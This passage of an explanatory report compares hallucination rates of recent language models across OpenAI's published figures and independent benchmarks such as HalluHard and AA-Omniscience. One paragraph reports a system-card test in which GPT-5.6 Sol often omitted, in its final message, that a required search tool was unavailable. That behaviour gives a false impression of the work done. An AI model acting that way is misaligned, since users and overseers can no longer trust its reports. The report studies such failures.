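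OpenAI denied that reasoning models inherently hallucinate more. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* suggests that these models may just be wordier and more willing to speculate. Wordiness cannot explain the SimpleQA results, because each question requires only one short answer. The newer models must have attempted more questions, got more of their attempts wrong, or both.

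By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 reversed this rise in August 2025. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on prompts from real ChatGPT use, with web search on. Two of them, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, reason before they answer, while GPT-4o and gpt-5-main answer directly.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
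|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

These figures imply that gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per response than o3 and only about 6% fewer correct ones. The tradeoff was worse for gpt-5-main, which made about 38% fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o and 13% fewer correct ones.

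Search greatly reduces these rates. On prompts from FActScore, the biography test, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3. With search off, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives 3.7% and 24.2%. Without search, o3 did much worse on this test than GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, which answer directly and both stayed below 7%. A rate measured with search on is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model will hallucinate in an app without search.

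### Improvements without a baseline

In 2026, OpenAI reported only relative improvements when it announced two updates to ChatGPT's everyday models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The post does not give the number of prompts, the grading method, the search setting or either model's actual error rate, so the 52.5% reduction could be, for example, a fall from 10% to 4.75% or from 1% to 0.475%.

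The reduction may also depend on answer length. If an old model makes 20 claims per answer with 2 errors, and a new one makes 10 claims with 1 error, the new model makes 50% fewer false claims, but its error rate is still 10%. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter "without losing substance", but does not report the number of correct claims, which it did report for GPT-5.

OpenAI's August update, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), reports that responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model for free users. The May figure is for claims rather than responses, so multiplying the two improvements would be meaningless.

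Length matters even more when the measure is the share of responses that contain an error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance. Shortening the answers from 30 claims to 10 would reduce the share with an error by 60% without making any single claim more reliable. OpenAI designed this update to leave out unnecessary detail, so shorter answers may account for part of the improvement.

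### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI published error rates for its flagship model in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 4.2% for the model on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its table has no results on this benchmark for Claude or Gemini models. The table shows each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so users who choose a faster setting may see more errors. The comparison also doesn't use the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that received the August update for everyday chats, and Astra's advantage over that version could be smaller.

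The figures changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the original figures and 79% lower in the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run and with the exact version and setup. A variation of a few points could be as large as Astra's 4.2% rate.

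Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card, the technical document released with the model, barely describes the internal hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does explain that its hallucination test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. It warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

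Choosing prompts this way may also favour the new model. If some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol or close relatives, the test contains questions that model is known to fail, but it was not built around Astra's failures. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges this effect in another test, where older models do badly partly because the attacks were designed to defeat them.

The system card also covers false impressions that the model gives about its own work. One test uses a task that normally requires web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

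Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's error rates for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, on prompts that tend to induce errors. The 22.3% below is calculated from a reported fall of 18 percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | 22.3% | 4.3% |

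The old model at maximum effort came close to the new one at low effort, so the choice of effort matters about as much here as the choice of model. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that the result is specific to this benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Independent researchers have built harder tests with published methods. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

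For each claim, an automatic judge searches the web and opens the sources. It checks whether the cited source exists and the model has identified it correctly, and whether the source's content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. In programming, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, function or argument.

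| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, and without search a model has to recall its sources from memory, so the averages do not mean that 60% of Claude's statements were false. Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate but slightly raised its rate on code, and it did not help GPT-5.2 on law.

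Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. The middle column below is the total minus the claims with a bad reference.

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Real source, but no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| With search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| With search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

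Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers. Even with search, almost half of GPT-5.2's claims cited a real source that did not support them. A user who only checks that the link works would miss these errors.

Part of the difference between the models may come from the sources they chose. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are mainly available as PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was right and 87.9% about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time. The judge may also miss the passage that supports a claim, because it reads at most about 1,500 words of selected passages.

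In law, research and medicine, errors became more common as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, probably because the model's input includes its earlier answers. Errors in code became less common because the follow-up questions tended to be about smaller problems.

In a separate test with 350 short questions, the models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains just enough about an obscure real title to encourage a guess, and nothing about an invented one. A developer who tests abstention only with invented works may therefore overestimate how well a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

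### Claude and Gemini on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' test of specialist facts, covers newer Claude and Gemini models. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower the score. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 with a score of 13.

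The top scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, are much higher than those from 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The rise probably understates the progress, because the new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorizing the published questions does not seem to explain the rise, since scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

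The published figures are enough to work out approximately how two of the leaders reached their scores.

| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model but was wrong nearly five times as often as Carbon. The last column exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the questions a model got right. Fable failed to answer 32 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to about 22 of those 32.

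If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable close to zero. Carbon would be the better choice for users who cannot easily check answers, though others may still prefer Fable.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on the index. Together, these results imply it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

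In another of its tests, Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to legal work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

### Longer reasoning

The comparison between o1 and o3 is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because the two models also differ in their training. Fan and colleagues ran a better test on the legal questions, changing only the reasoning effort of one model. They checked up to five claims per response. The last column is calculated from their other figures.

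| Model | Effort | Claims checked | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

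Some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but more effort did not help consistently. Claude's error rate hardly changed, but Claude made more claims at high effort and therefore about 19% more errors. The true increase may be larger, because the limit of five claims per response excludes additional claims in long answers.

Other comparisons are also mixed. Across all four HalluHard subjects, DeepSeek's reasoning model had a hallucination rate of 76.8%, compared with 75.8% for the version that answers directly. *HalluWorld* (2026), which compares models' answers with a reference model of an artificial world, found that thinking helped slightly in its hardest settings, lowering the rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's results for GPT-6.1 Terra show a much larger benefit, but on prompts that OpenAI selected.

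Reasoning also affected abstention differently across models. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often when it reasoned first, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek showed the opposite trend. They conclude that reasoning has to be "effective" to reduce hallucination, but they offer no way to recognize effective reasoning except by its results, so the conclusion does not explain the pattern.

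### One model, many error rates

The GPT-5 results show how much a hallucination rate depends on the test. The 1.4% rate for summaries is Vectara's result, as reported in TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. The OpenAI and HalluHard rows are for gpt-5-thinking.

| Test | What the rate counts | Search | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's summaries | Summaries with unsupported content | Source supplied | 1.4% |
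| FActScore prompts (OpenAI) | False claims | On | 1.0% |
| FActScore prompts (OpenAI) | False claims | Off | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT prompts (OpenAI) | False claims | On | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Questions answered wrongly | Off | 43.7% |
| HalluHard | Claims without support from the cited source, or code responses with an invention | Off | 64.8% |

These rates cannot be averaged or ranked, because the tests measure different things. In summarization tests the model is given the article, while in SimpleQA Verified it must answer questions about obscure facts from memory. HalluHard requires a correct source as well as a correct claim. The tests also use different automatic graders and differ in how they treat a model that withholds an answer. HalluHard checks only claims that come with a citation, so a model could lower its rate by making fewer, safer claims.

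Model rankings can change from one test or setting to another. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 without search but worse with it. OpenAI's o3, known for its errors on PersonQA, had the lowest error rate in *HalluWorld*'s hardest settings, at 15.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and both Claude 4.6 models.
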